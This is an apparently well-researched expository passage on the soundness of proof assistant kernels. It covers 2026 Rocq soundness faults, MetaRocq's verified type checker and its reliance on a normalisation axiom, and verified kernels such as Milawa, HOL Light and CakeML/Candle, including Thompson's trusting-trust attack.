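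The demonstration of this fault needs two axioms about equality between types, both of which follow from univalence, the axiom that equivalent types are equal. The OSV entry attributes the fault to the guard check because the axioms are consistent with the underlying calculus. In an older list, the developers describe a similar conflict between the guard condition and propositional extensionality as "not a bug per se" but an incompatibility discovered late. Either way, users of these axioms could prove `False`, but the published demonstration doesn't work in a development without them.

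**CVE-2026-72714.** Users can switch off universe checking inside a module, and the setting is supposed to lapse when the module ends. According to VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, Rocq kept the setting in two places and restored only one. The command that reports the setting showed the check as on, but it was still off in the graph of universe constraints. From then on, the kernel accepted terms like those in Hurkens's paradox.

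This last fault is the most likely of the four to cause trouble by accident. A user who disables the check for one module would get no universe errors in later code, and so would have no reason to suspect a problem. The guard faults, by contrast, require unusual patterns of recursion. None of the four needs a plugin. For the universe fault and the two guard faults that need no axioms, the command `Print Assumptions` lists no assumptions for the false theorem.

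The sources disagree about which release repaired what:

| Fault | What the kernel failed to do | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72703 | Examine calls between nested functions | 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72705 | Follow a function passed to a recursive helper | 9.2.0 |
| CVE-2026-72704 | Recheck the recursive tree after a change of type | No fixed release on record |
| CVE-2026-72714 | Switch the universe check back on | Probably 9.3.0 |

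The evidence is clearest for the fault in calls between nested functions. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026) links it to correction 21684, which the Rocq Prover changelog lists under version 9.2.0 and describes only as fixing "the detection and treatment of uniform arguments of nested fixpoints". Someone who read that line in March 2026 would not have learned that earlier versions could prove `False`. VulnCheck credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, of the group MOABI, with both faults that it lists as fixed in 9.2.0, so these probably came out of Stérin's search. The CVEs appeared about five months after the release.

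VulnCheck's advisory says that no fix is available for the universe fault, but this was probably out of date within weeks. On 24 July, gares (2026) announced a release candidate for version 9.3 on the Rocq forum, with the final release due about a month later. Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026) shows that Fedora, a Linux distribution, closed its ticket for the fault in October with packages of version 9.3.0. However, Red Hat Bugzilla also gives 9.3.0 for the recursive-helper fault, which VulnCheck lists as fixed in 9.2.0, and the same Fedora update closed both tickets. The version in a ticket is therefore the one Fedora was shipping when it closed the ticket, and an earlier release may already have contained the repair. Fedora's ticket is the only evidence that the universe fault was repaired, so 9.3.0 is the likely but not certain fix.

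In August, a fix for the fault involving a change of type had been proposed but still not merged. OffSeq's vulnerability data page, *CVE-2026-72704* (2026), listed no fixed version on 21 November. It recorded public demonstration code but no known attacks using the fault. VulnCheck rates all four faults medium severity, at 6.8 out of 10. The score is based on an attack in which the attacker gets someone to process a file on their own machine, which harms the integrity of the result. That fits a person who accepts proofs from strangers much better than one who checks only their own work.

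### How much belongs in a kernel

People who think that Rocq's kernel does too much can cite this record. Paulson is the best-known advocate of simpler logics. HOL Light and Isabelle's main logic, Isabelle/HOL, use simple type theory, in which a type cannot depend on a value. For instance, they have no type of lists of length n, so the user has to state the length as a separate condition. Simple type theory needs no hierarchy of universes, and the two systems' kernels have no guard condition because code outside the kernel translates recursive definitions into non-recursive ones and proves the expected equations from them.

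Most of Rocq's recorded bugs could not have occurred in a kernel like HOL Light's. Modules, universes, primitive projections and the conversion machinery account for 34 of the 49 entries for fixed bugs, and HOL Light's kernel has no counterpart to these except some simple rules for functions. The four bugs of August 2026 also involve features that HOL Light's kernel lacks.

Users of richer type theories reply that a logic has to be convenient as well as safe. Modern algebra and geometry are full of families of structures, such as a ring for every open set of a space. In Rocq or Lean, each ring in the family can be its own type, and the type checker catches many attempts to mix up elements of different rings. In simple type theory, the user has to represent the rings as sets and prove repeatedly that elements belong to the right one. Some doubted that simple type theory could handle schemes,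 the central objects of algebraic geometry. *Simple Type Theory is not too Simple*, by Anthony Bordg, Paulson and Wenda Li, showed that it could by formalising them in Isabelle/HOL. It is harder to settle how pleasant it is to build a large library this way, and mathematicians who have chosen Lean evidently prefer its types.

Computation is the other main reason for a larger kernel. Gonthier's proof of the four colour theorem has the kernel run a verified program on hundreds of cases. An LCF-style kernel would have to derive every step of that run. Rocq's fast evaluators avoid this, but they account for more of the listed bugs than any other component. Someone who never uses them, even indirectly through a tactic such as `lra`, loses speed but avoids the fifteen bugs that were confined to them.

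A proof assistant with a simple logic can still be unsound. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle/HOL accepted a contradiction because it failed to detect certain circular definitions. A rich logic also doesn't require every feature of Rocq's kernel. Lean has dependent types and universes, but its kernel handles recursion only through induction principles and needs no guard checker. If Stérin's result for Lean reflects more than the quality of the tips, this smaller set of features is a plausible reason. In that case, Paulson's simpler logic would not be the only remedy.

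In Rocq 9.0, Pédrot tightened the conditions for template polymorphism and made it a special case of universe polymorphism, so the kernel no longer treats it as a separate mechanism with its own global constraints. Version 9.2, however, restored `native_compute` for users of OCaml 5. According to the Rocq Prover changelog, this support relies on processor-specific code and works only on some x86 systems.

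## The Coq type checker proved correct in Coq

Developers can avoid kernel bugs by simplifying the logic, or by keeping the logic and proving by machine that a type checker implements it correctly. The MetaRocq project, formerly MetaCoq, has done the latter for most of Rocq's language, with a new checker written in Gallina. The project grew out of Template-Coq, a plugin Gregory Malecha developed during his doctorate to turn Gallina terms into data that a Gallina program can inspect. Sozeau credits the later results to a team of eleven.

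### Terms and typing rules as data types

Proving a checker correct requires an exact statement of what it should accept, and Rocq didn't have a complete one. In slides for the research network EuroProofNet, Sozeau calls the reference manual "semi-formal and partial" and mentions discrepancies with the OCaml code. MetaRocq's developers therefore wrote their own specification, for a calculus close to Rocq's that they call PCUIC (Polymorphic, Cumulative Calculus of Inductive Constructions). Published theory didn't always help, and Sozeau reports that they had to reconstruct the treatment of subtyping between inductive types from the OCaml code.

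PCUIC represents terms as values of an ordinary inductive type. This excerpt is slightly simplified:

```
Inductive term :=
  | tRel (n : nat)                        (* a variable *)
  | tSort (u : universe)                  (* Prop, Set, Type *)
  | tProd (x : name) (A B : term)         (* forall x : A, B *)
  | tLambda (x : name) (A t : term)       (* fun x : A => t *)
  | tApp (t u : term)                     (* t applied to u *)
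  | tInd (i : inductive)                  (* a type such as nat *)
  | tConstruct (i : inductive) (n : nat)  (* one of its constructors *)
  | ...
```

The remaining forms cover local definitions, named constants, `match`, record projections and recursive functions. The function `fun n : nat => S n` becomes

```
tLambda "n" (tInd nat) (tApp (tConstruct nat 1) (tRel 0))
```

The number 1 selects the second constructor of `nat`, counting from 0, and `tRel 0` refers to the nearest enclosing binder.

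Rocq's kernel stores a function together with an array of all its arguments, which saves memory but complicates proofs. PCUIC applies a function to one argument at a time. MetaRocq therefore also has a syntax close to the kernel's, and a proof that typing in it is equivalent to typing in PCUIC. The translation to PCUIC also removes casts, so it drops any request to use `vm_compute` or `native_compute`.

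The typing rules form another inductive type, with one constructor per rule. This is the rule for applications:

```
| type_App t x A B u :
    Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : tProd x A B ->
    Σ ; Γ ⊢ u : A ->
    Σ ; Γ ⊢ tApp t u : B{0 := u}
```

`Σ` is the list of global definitions, and `B{0 := u}` is `B` with `u` in place of variable 0. The rule is otherwise the same as the application rule in the section on what the kernel checks. A value of type `Σ ; Γ ⊢ t : T` is a derivation, a tree of rules that ends in the judgement that `t` has type `T`. Since derivations are data, the developers can prove theorems about them by induction.

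A specification doesn't have to run, so it can be simpler than the program it describes. For universes, PCUIC requires only that some assignment of numbers satisfies the constraints, while the checker, like the kernel, looks for forbidden cycles in a graph. Suppose the constraints are `i < j` and `j ≤ k`. `Set` has the value 0, and an ordinary level must be at least 1. The longest path from `Set` to each level gives its value: 1 for `i`, 2 for `j` and 2 for `k`. If a user adds `k ≤ i`, the three levels form a cycle that would require `i < i`, so no assignment works. Sozeau and colleagues proved that the graph test succeeds exactly when a suitable assignment exists. Their algorithm is slower than the kernel's, but the rest of the checker relies only on that equivalence, so a faster algorithm with its own proof could replace it.

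### Confluence, type preservation and principal types

Rules copied from a program may include its mistakes, so the developers tested the specification by proving that PCUIC has several properties that the checker also relies on.

- **Confluence**: if a term reduces to two different terms, those two can reduce further to a common one.
- **Type preservation**: if `t` has type `T` and reduces to `u`, then `u` has type `T`.
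- **Principal types**: every well-typed term has a smallest type, which is a subtype of all its other types. For example, `nat` has the types `Set`, `Type(1)`, `Type(2)` and so on, and `Set` is the smallest.

Without confluence, the result of comparing two terms could depend on the order of the reduction steps. Type preservation lets the checker reduce a term without rechecking its type after each step. Principal types let it infer one type for a term and then test whether that type is a subtype of the required one.

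The proof of confluence uses a function that performs every reduction step visible in a term at once. For the term `(fun x => S x) ((fun y => y) 0)`, the result is `S 0`. Reducing only the outer application gives `S ((fun y => y) 0)`, and reducing only the inner one gives `(fun x => S x) 0`. In both cases, one more round of reduction gives `S 0`. The proof shows that whichever of the visible steps someone takes first, one more round always reaches the same term. Local definitions make this much harder to prove, because a variable defined by `let` can reduce to its definition anywhere in its scope. The proof therefore has to follow reductions in the context as well as in the term.

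Type preservation fails in Rocq for some uses of `match` on coinductive types, which describe infinite data such as streams. Eduardo Giménez knew of the problem when he introduced these types in 1996, and accepted it to keep type checking decidable. MetaRocq's theorem excludes those uses of `match`.

The developers also needed strengthening, the property that removing an unused variable from the context does not affect typing. A direct induction fails because the cumulativity rule allows a derivation to pass through an intermediate type that mentions the variable, even if the final type doesn't. Meven Lennon-Bertrand solved this with a second version of the rules that separates inferring a type from checking against a given one. Derivations in this version use cumulativity only where necessary, which makes strengthening easy to prove.

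While designing these new rules, the team found a mistake in Coq's own rule for `match`. The rule required two sets of universe levels to be equal where subtyping should have been enough, and it compared parameters that might not have the same type. As a result, a well-typed `match` could become ill-typed after a permitted change to the universe levels of the value it examined, so Coq rejected terms it should have accepted. Hugo Herbelin and Pierre-Marie Pédrot changed how Coq represents `match`, and version 8.14 included the fix.

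### A checker that returns a derivation

An ordinary type checker returns a type or an error message. MetaRocq's also returns evidence for its answer. In simplified form, the type of its main function is:

```
infer : forall Γ t, well_formed Γ ->
          { A : term | Γ ⊢ t : A } + { forall A, Γ ⊢ t : A -> False }
```

For any term `t` in a well-formed context, `infer` returns either a type `A` with a derivation that `t` has type `A`, or a proof that `t` has no type. If a programmer made a mistake in `infer`, they could not supply this evidence, and Rocq would reject the definition.

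To type `add_zero 5`, with `add_zero` from the first section, the checker first infers that `add_zero` has type `forall n : nat, n + 0 = n`. If that type were not yet visibly a `forall`, the checker would reduce it until it was. It then infers the type of `5`, confirms that this is a subtype of `nat`, and returns `5 + 0 = 5`. The application rule combines the derivations for `add_zero` and `5` into one for `add_zero 5`.

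Suppose the user writes `5 5`. The checker infers `nat` for the first `5` and has to prove that `5 5` has no type. Every type of `5` is at least as large as `nat`, its smallest type, because Coq has principal types. Confluence ensures that `nat` can never match a `forall` type, so the application rule cannot apply.

Each derivation exists only to satisfy the type system. MetaRocq wraps it in a type that belongs to `Prop`, so extraction deletes it. The extracted checker therefore returns only a type or an error, as the OCaml kernel does.

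To check `t` against a given type `T`, the program infers a type for `t` and tests whether it is a subtype of `T`. Writing `check` for this test, two theorems hold for every well-formed context `Γ` and every proper type `T`:

```
Soundness       check Γ t T = true   ->   Γ ⊢ t : T
Completeness    Γ ⊢ t : T   ->   check Γ t T = true
```

If the checker accepts `t` as a term of type `T`, then PCUIC's rules give `t` that type, and the checker accepts every term that the rules allow. These two theorems show that the checker matches the rules, but neither implies that the rules are consistent.

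### Gödel's limit and the normalisation axiom

Rocq requires every function to terminate, including the checker. But the checker reduces terms, and a reduction step can make a term larger, so the guard condition alone would reject the natural definition. The developers therefore added strong normalisation as an axiom, which states that every sequence of reduction steps starting from a well-typed term ends. Given this axiom, the checker terminates because each recursive call works on a term that is further along in its reduction or on a part of the current term.

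"Coq Coq Correct!" had to assume strong normalisation because it implies Coq's consistency, which Coq can't prove itself, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose there were a closed proof `t` of `False`, without axioms. By normalisation, `t` reduces to a fully reduced term `v`, and by type preservation, `v` is also a proof of `False`. A fully reduced closed term of an inductive type starts with one of that type's constructors, but `False` has none, so `t` can't exist.

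In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent theory containing basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PCUIC is about as strong as Rocq, so a proof inside Rocq of strong normalisation for all of PCUIC would prove Rocq's consistency, which is possible only if Rocq is inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues know of no precise version of Gödel's theorem for Coq's calculus, but they expect it to apply because the argument also works for constructive arithmetic. MetaRocq's *Releases* lists consistency among the project's theorems, but that theorem depends on the normalisation axiom, so it doesn't contradict Gödel's.

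A stronger theory can prove normalisation. Sozeau explains that one can hope to prove the consistency of the calculus with n universes in a theory with n+1 universes. In principle, this would be enough for any single development, since each uses only finitely many universes. Bruno Barras did such a proof in Coq for a large fragment of the language, and Amin Timany and Sozeau wrote a pen-and-paper consistency proof in 2017 for a variant closer to PCUIC. Neither proof covers exactly the calculus that MetaRocq specifies.

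Meven Lennon-Bertrand's *What Does It Take to Certify a Conversion Checker?* separates three claims about a checker: that its positive answers are right, that its negative answers are right, and that it always answers. Only the last requires normalisation, which the axiom assumes. For positive answers, a property called injectivity is enough. For function types, this means that if `forall x : A, B` and `forall x : A', B'` are convertible, then so are `A` and `A'`, and `B` and `B'`. Injectivity does not imply that the logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out proving it. Correct negative answers need similar properties for terms.

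A checker verified in this way could run forever if normalisation failed, but it would never accept an ill-typed term. Lennon-Bertrand proved this in Rocq in 2025, in about 10,000 additional lines, for a much smaller calculus with a single universe and a few basic types. The calculus includes eta conversion, which MetaRocq leaves out. One of the two verified algorithms compares terms without tracking their types, as Rocq's kernel does. MetaRocq's checker still uses the normalisation axiom in its definition, so all the theorems about the checker depend on that axiom.

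### Is the proof circular?

Sozeau and colleagues describe their work as a move from a trusted code base to a trusted theory base. Users of the verified checker have to trust PCUIC's rules and the axiom instead of thousands of lines of OCaml. According to slides by Théo Winterhalter, a member of the team, the syntax and rules take about 500 lines, not counting the specification of the guard condition and the normalisation axiom. An expert can read the rules and compare them with the literature.

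Coq's OCaml kernel checked the proof that the new checker is correct, so if the kernel has a soundness bug, it could have accepted a false correctness theorem. The theorem therefore cannot provide certainty to someone who has no confidence in the kernel. Running the verified checker on its own correctness proof wouldn't help much. A rejection would reveal a problem, but a faulty checker might well accept a faulty proof about itself.

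The theorem is still good evidence for someone who thinks the kernel is mostly reliable. The new checker can accept a bad term only if its authors made a mistake and a kernel bug let through a false step in the proof that should have exposed it. This coincidence is unlikely, because most known soundness bugs need an unusual construction and the authors were not looking for one. It is still possible, since MetaRocq's proofs use a lot of nested recursion, because terms contain lists of terms, and the guard checker has had faults in just that area.

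Some of the evidence that the proof is more than an empty self-check doesn't depend on the kernel. The proof attempt exposed the mistake in Coq's rule for `match`, which anyone can confirm by reading the rule and trying an example.

The argument is weaker against a deliberate attacker, who could use a kernel bug to "prove" that a malicious checker is correct. Checking the proof with a program that has different bugs helps guard against this.

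### What the 2020 version assumed

The first version of the checker, from 2020, relied on several unproved statements about PCUIC. By 2021 the team had proved most of them, and in 2024 Sozeau and colleagues published a checker with proofs of soundness and completeness.

| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Confluence | Proved | Proved |
| Type preservation and principal types | Assumed, with proofs in progress | Proved |
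| Soundness of the checker | Proved from those assumptions | Proved |
| Completeness of the checker | Not proved | Proved |
| Positivity condition | Taken as given | Checked |
| Guard condition | Taken as given | Taken as given |
| Strong normalisation | Assumed | Assumed |
| Modules, template polymorphism, eta | Left out | Left out |

"Taken as given" means that the specification contains an unspecified test and assumes that it behaves well. For the guard condition, the 2020 version assumes that a function which passes the test still passes after a reduction step. Otherwise a well-typed function could reduce to one that the rules reject, and type preservation would fail. The normalisation axiom is also true only if every function that the test accepts terminates. If the test were Rocq's actual guard checker, any bug that let through a non-terminating function would make the axiom false,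 and the correctness theorems that assume it would guarantee nothing.

Sozeau explained in 2021 that the verified checker could not process most of Coq's standard library, because the library uses eta conversion and template polymorphism throughout and the checker supported neither. The 2020 version could not check its own formalisation for a similar reason. The checker also left out modules, which Sozeau regards as mostly independent of the typing of terms, though they make up a significant share of the kernel's code.

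The project has taken a lot of work. In 2020 it had about 17,000 lines of specifications, 30,000 lines of proofs and 3,000 lines of documentation, and took around ten minutes to compile. Sozeau counted about 100,000 lines of OCaml and Coq in 2021, and Lennon-Bertrand put the total at more than 200,000 in 2025. That is roughly ten lines for every line of the OCaml kernel, which also has features that MetaRocq doesn't cover. Work continues, and a package page from Rocq (2026) lists a release for Rocq 9.2 dated 16 June 2026.

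In 2020 the team also compared the extracted, verified checker with the kernel on a proof from a library for homotopy type theory. Averaged over ten runs, the verified checker took 0.015 seconds and the kernel 0.002. Much of the difference arose because the verified checker looked up definitions by searching a list and comparing names letter by letter, while the kernel uses a hash table. One example is weak evidence about large developments, where some checks may be feasible only with the kernel's fast evaluators. But many people who only want to recheck a finished proof would accept a slowdown of seven or eight times.

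### From a Gallina function to a running program

The theorems are about a Gallina function, which the team had to translate into another language to run at a reasonable speed. Their first attempt failed because Coq's extraction produced OCaml code that the compiler rejected as ill-typed. The cause was partly a bug in extraction and partly a known limitation with functions whose number of arguments depends on a value. The team worked around the problem by rewriting part of the checker, and then set out to verify the first stage of extraction, called erasure.

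Erasure replaces every type and every proof in a program with a dummy value, written □. For example, the identity function takes a type and an element of that type:

```
(fun (A : Type) (a : A) => a) nat 3      becomes      (fun A a => a) □ 3
```

Both programs evaluate to 3. In general, if a well-typed program `t` without free variables evaluates to `v`, then the erased version of `t` evaluates to an erased version of `v`. If `v` is plain data such as a number, it contains nothing to erase, so the two results are identical.

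The theorem has to say "an erased version" because the order of the steps can matter. Sozeau and colleagues give this example:

```
(fun X : Type => (1, fun x : X => x)) Type
```

The program evaluates to a pair of the number 1 and the identity function on types. Erasing that pair gives `(1, □)`, because a function that returns types has no computational use. Erasing the program first and then running it gives `(1, fun x => x)`, because `X` could still have been an ordinary data type at that point. The difference is harmless, so the proof uses a relation that allows such parts to be erased but does not require it.

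If a `match` on a proof remains after erasure, the program can still run it, because the kernel restricts such matches to at most one branch.

The output of erasure is an untyped functional program, which another compiler has to turn into machine code. Several projects continue from there:

- CertiCoq compiles erased programs to C, and the verified compiler CompCert can translate the C code to assembly. The EuroProofNet slides also list WebAssembly, a format for web browsers, as a target.
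- A second compiler translates erased programs into Malfunction, a notation for the OCaml compiler's untyped internal language. MetaRocq describes the correctness proofs as part of a preprint, *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml*. Since the output skips OCaml's type checker, it also avoids the problem that stopped the first attempt, but users still have to trust the rest of the OCaml compiler.
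- Annenkov, Milo and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq*, added type information to the erased programs so that they could serve as a basis for extraction to functional languages. Their inlining and similar transformations produce a proof for each program they transform.

The verified erasure can also process large programs. A copy of MetaRocq's documentation on Gitpedia mentions a test that runs erasure on the verified type checker and on the erasure program itself.

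Users can already run the extracted checker from inside Rocq. According to MetaCoq's documentation, the command `MetaCoq SafeCheck` applies it to a term, and `MetaCoq CoqCheck` runs the ordinary kernel on the same term so users can compare running times. However, an OCaml plugin must first translate the term and the definitions it uses into MetaRocq's data type. The plugin has not been proved correct, so it belongs to the trusted base. In 2024, Sozeau and colleagues still described verified extraction of the checker as future work.

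Researchers have verified kernels for smaller languages more completely. *McTT* (Jang, Gaulin and colleagues, 2025) verifies every step of a kernel for a core type theory except lexing the input and printing the output.

### Formalising the guard checker

In 2021, Sozeau reported that the team was working on a definition of the guard checker in Coq. In June 2025, the work of Tan and Forster still had "Towards" in its title, suggesting that it was unfinished. The main difficulty is working out what the OCaml code is meant to do. Christine Paulin wrote the first version of the code in 1994. The slides by Tan and Forster reproduce long stretches of it with Tan's notes and questions. Next to the function that limits how size information passes through a `match`, Tan asks, "what is this predicate thing about?" In another note, Tan suggests that Maxime Dénès, who wrote the first version of the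 function, might be able to explain it.

In 2024, Herbelin relaxed the condition again to make nested recursive functions easier to write. VulnCheck dates the fault in calls between nested functions to Coq 8.20, which came out that year, so the relaxation may have introduced it. With a formal specification, anyone making such a change could have tried to prove that the new version still rejects non-terminating functions, and the proof would have failed at the unchecked calls.

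Even a complete formalisation could not prove that every accepted function terminates, because Gödel's theorem rules that out for Rocq as a whole. But it could reduce the problem to a better understood one by proving that every accepted function can be rewritten with induction principles such as `nat_ind`. It would then be enough to assume normalisation for a calculus that has only those principles. Sozeau and colleagues named such a reduction as a long-term goal in 2019. Timany and Sozeau's consistency proof would help, because it already concerns a calculus with induction principles instead of general recursion.

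### Which known bugs the verified checker would avoid

The missing substitution in Coq 8.3 and 8.4 is the clearest example of a bug that verification would catch. The faulty kernel assigned an arbitrary type `A` to a `match` that returns the number 0. If the verified checker had contained the same mistake, its soundness proof would have failed, because PCUIC's rules give the `match` the type `nat`. If the rules had also contained the mistake, the proof of type preservation would have failed, because a term of type `A` would reduce to 0, which has type `nat`.

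By contrast, the verification doesn't cover the bug that made the virtual machine confuse constructors in types with more than 256 of them. MetaRocq doesn't model the virtual machine, and it numbers constructors with natural numbers, which have no upper limit.

Coq's list of critical bugs can be sorted in the same way. The 49 fixed bugs divide roughly as follows:

| Group of fixed bugs | Number | Within the verified part? |
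|---|---|---|
| Typing, apart from the guard condition | 4 | Yes |
| Universes, apart from template polymorphism | 4 | Yes |
| Primitive projections, apart from the guard condition | 1 | Mostly |
| Default conversion method | 4 | Mostly |
| Guard condition | 5 | No, taken as given |
| Template polymorphism | 3 | No |
| Modules | 5 | No |
| Fast evaluators only | 15 | No |
| Clashes with library axioms, apart from the guard condition | 5 | No |
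| Other | 3 | Unclear |

The verification covers the subject of at most 13 of the 49 bugs, and 33 are clearly outside it. Thirteen is an upper limit because a bug in a covered subject can still involve something PCUIC lacks, such as eta or machine integers in a conversion bug. A "yes" also applies only to the verified checker. The OCaml kernel could still have any of these bugs, since no proof connects the two programs.

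The eight recent inconsistencies from the previous section all lie outside the verified part. Six were in the guard checker, and one involved functors, which are outside the verified part because MetaRocq does not model modules. In the remaining one, Rocq failed to switch universe checking back on. MetaRocq verifies a universe check, but the check itself was correct, and MetaRocq does not model the setting that switches it on and off.

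VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions omits unsafe universe checking* documents a fault in the command `Print Assumptions`. A user can prove `False` in a module with universe checking switched off, then pass the result to a functor that inlines it, so that Rocq copies the proof into the functor's body. The copy loses the record that the check was off, so `Print Assumptions` reports no assumptions. The separate checker `coqchk` rejects the compiled file. Rocq's developers list the fault as unfixed and rate the risk as moderate for people who don't run `coqchk`.

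This pattern arises because MetaRocq's team began with the part of Rocq that has the best theory behind it, and programmers make fewer mistakes when they implement rules they can look up. The guard checker has no such rules. Verifying it would therefore probably prevent more new bugs than further work on the typing rules, though it would not prevent bugs in the fast evaluators.

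## Kernels verified in other systems

MetaRocq's theorems are about a Gallina function, and no proof yet connects that function to the machine code that runs. Two provers with simpler logics, Milawa and Candle, have proofs that extend to their machine code. Most other projects, like MetaRocq, verify only a program in a high-level language.

The goal is older than any of these systems. In 1991, Arthan's *On Formal Specification of a Proof Tool* described an LCF-style prover in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. Arthan thought it "both unnecessary and unfeasible" to prove that the prover did everything correctly. He thought it enough to prove that nobody could use it to derive a falsehood. One of his conditions was that if every recorded theorem follows from the axioms before a command, the same must hold afterwards. A prover that starts with no theorems and meets this condition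 can never record one that doesn't follow from the axioms. Arthan had not proved the condition for his design, though work had begun on a similar specification for the prover HOL.

### Milawa, from its logic to machine code

Jared Davis modelled Milawa on NQTHM and its successor ACL2. Its logic is a small version of Lisp, with natural numbers, symbols, pairs and a dozen primitive functions. It has no types, so its kernel needs no universes. For each recursive definition, the user must prove termination by naming a measure, such as the length of a list, and showing that it shrinks at each recursive call. This rules out definitions such as f(x) = 1 + f(x). Rocq needs a guard checker for this, whereas Milawa's kernel only has to check another proof.

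Proofs that use only primitive steps soon become enormous. Milawa therefore lets the user replace the kernel's proof checker. The user writes a more powerful checker and proves that it accepts only what is provable from the original rules. If the current checker accepts that proof, the new one replaces it. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes a start-up sequence that does this repeatedly. Level 2 adds rules of propositional logic, level 10 adds conditional rewriting, and by level 11 a single proof step can be a whole tactic. Rocq's proof by reflection also relies on programs that have been proved correct, but it leaves the kernel unchanged.

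Davis and Myreen proved three things in HOL4, an LCF-style prover from the same family as HOL Light:

- Milawa's logic is sound.
- The kernel's source code, 1,700 lines of Lisp, follows that logic.
- The runtime system executes the source code correctly.

Unusually, the two wrote their own Lisp runtime, Jitawa, instead of verifying an existing Lisp system. A typical Lisp or OCaml system has 15 to 50 MB of source code, while an LCF-style prover has at most a few thousand lines that matter for soundness. Jitawa has its own compiler, parser and garbage collector, and consists of 8,200 lines of verified x86 machine code. An unverified 200-line C program allocates the memory and starts Jitawa.

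Together the three results prove that when Milawa's kernel runs on Jitawa, it accepts only statements that are true in the semantics of its logic, whatever extensions the user installs. The theorem is about a formal model of part of the x86 instruction set, so it assumes that the chip matches the model. It doesn't cover the user interface, which is unsound on purpose. Users can skip proofs or add axioms while they explore, and then save finished proofs to files for the verified kernel to check.

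HOL4 could prove Milawa's logic consistent without extra assumptions because higher-order logic is much stronger. It cannot prove this for HOL Light, whose logic is essentially the same as HOL4's.

### How a stronger logic proves a weaker one consistent

HOL Light's kernel is about 400 lines of OCaml, with ten inference rules and three axioms. In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, used it to prove HOL consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which forced MetaRocq to assume normalisation, applies here too, so Harrison used a slightly stronger logic for the proof than the one he was proving consistent.

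His proof interprets the logic in terms of sets. The type `bool` stands for the set of the two truth values. The type `ind` of individuals stands for an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. A function type stands for the set of all functions between the sets of its two parts. Every closed term then stands for an element of its type's set, and a statement, being a term of type `bool`, stands for true or false. The argument has four steps:

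1. Each axiom stands for true.
2. Each rule leads from truths to truths. One rule takes the theorems `p = q` and `p` and produces `q`. If `p = q` stands for true, then `p` and `q` have the same truth value. Since `p` stands for true, so does `q`.
3. By induction on the length of the derivation, every theorem stands for true.
4. `False` stands for false, so it is not a theorem.

None of these steps is deep. The extra strength is needed to make room for the sets. To carry out the argument inside HOL, Harrison needed a single type big enough to contain the sets for all HOL types, but HOL has no such type. `ind -> bool` stands for a set as large as the collection of all sets of natural numbers, `(ind -> bool) -> bool` stands for a larger one, and so on. Every HOL type appears somewhere in this series, and a larger type always follows it.

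Harrison gave two solutions. One adds an axiom that there is a type larger than the power set of any set smaller than the type itself. HOL with this axiom proves ordinary HOL consistent. The other proves the consistency of a weaker HOL, which lacks the axiom that `ind` is infinite. Every type can then stand for a finite set, which a natural number can encode, so ordinary HOL is strong enough for the proof.

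This proof offers little reassurance to someone who doubts the foundations, because if HOL were inconsistent, HOL with an extra axiom would be inconsistent too. But it is useful for finding mistakes in the rules. Substitution is a classic source of these mistakes, and Arthan remarked that people frequently define it vaguely or incorrectly. For example, the statement "some number x differs from y" is true for every y. If a program replaces y with x without first renaming the bound variable, the result is "some number x differs from x", which is false. A substitution rule with this fault would fail at step 2.

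Harrison's proof left out the mechanisms for defining new constants and types. He also translated the OCaml kernel into logical functions by hand, so an error in the translation could have hidden an error in the program. In 2014 Ramana Kumar, Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens extended the work to definitions, using HOL4.

Richer type theories need much larger sets. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* cites his 2019 argument that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard set theory, remains consistent with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals added. An inaccessible cardinal is a size too large to reach from smaller collections by taking sets of subsets and unions. Lean's universes need a succession of these cardinals, while HOL needs only the single large type.

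### Thompson's attack and the Candle prover

Even a perfect proof about a kernel's source code may not protect users if the compiler that builds the kernel has been tampered with. Ken Thompson explained how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a C compiler that recognises the source code of the Unix login program and compiles it with a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second change that makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new compiler. The attacker can then delete both changes from the source, and every compiler built from it with the altered compiler will still contain them.

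The same attack could target a proof assistant's kernel instead of the login program. When compiling the kernel, an altered OCaml compiler might add a branch that accepts one particular term as a proof of `False`. The theorem about the kernel's source would still be true, but the running program would be unsound.

To close this gap, a compiler needs a proof that its output behaves like its input. A toy compiler for sums shows the principle. It translates an expression into instructions for a machine that keeps its numbers on a stack:

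```
compile (Num n)    = [Push n]
compile (Plus a b) = compile a ++ compile b ++ [Add]

run (compile e) stack = eval e :: stack
```

The last line is the correctness theorem: running the compiled code puts the value of `e` on top of the stack and leaves the rest unchanged. For a number, this is immediate. For a sum of `a` and `b`, assume the theorem holds for both. The code for `a` pushes the value of `a`, the code for `b` pushes the value of `b` above it, and `Add` replaces the two with their sum. By induction, the theorem holds for every expression.

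A real compiler goes through many intermediate languages, and each translation needs such a theorem. CakeML, a dialect of ML, has a compiler with a proof of this kind in HOL4. In simplified form, the theorem is that if `compile P = M`, then whatever the machine code `M` does, the program `P` could have done, except that `M` may stop early when it runs out of memory. For a kernel, the argument combines three facts:

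1. The source program `P` reports only true statements.
2. `compile P = M`.
3. `M` does nothing that `P` could not have done, apart from stopping early.

It follows that `M` reports only true statements. Thompson's attack threatens the second fact. If someone runs a binary of the verified compiler that was built by an untrustworthy compiler, its output might not be `M`. CakeML's developers therefore evaluated the compile function on the compiler's own source inside HOL4. HOL4's kernel checked each step, and the result was a theorem containing the machine code itself, so no other compiler could have altered the code.

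An attacker could still target HOL4 with a compiler that recognises HOL4's source and builds a kernel that accepts a false equation about `compile`. The fault would have to produce the wrong bytes in this one case and go unnoticed in all of HOL4's other uses. Thompson also warned that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same trick. The CakeML theorem does not protect against attacks at those levels, because it assumes that the right bytes are in memory and that the processor follows its model.

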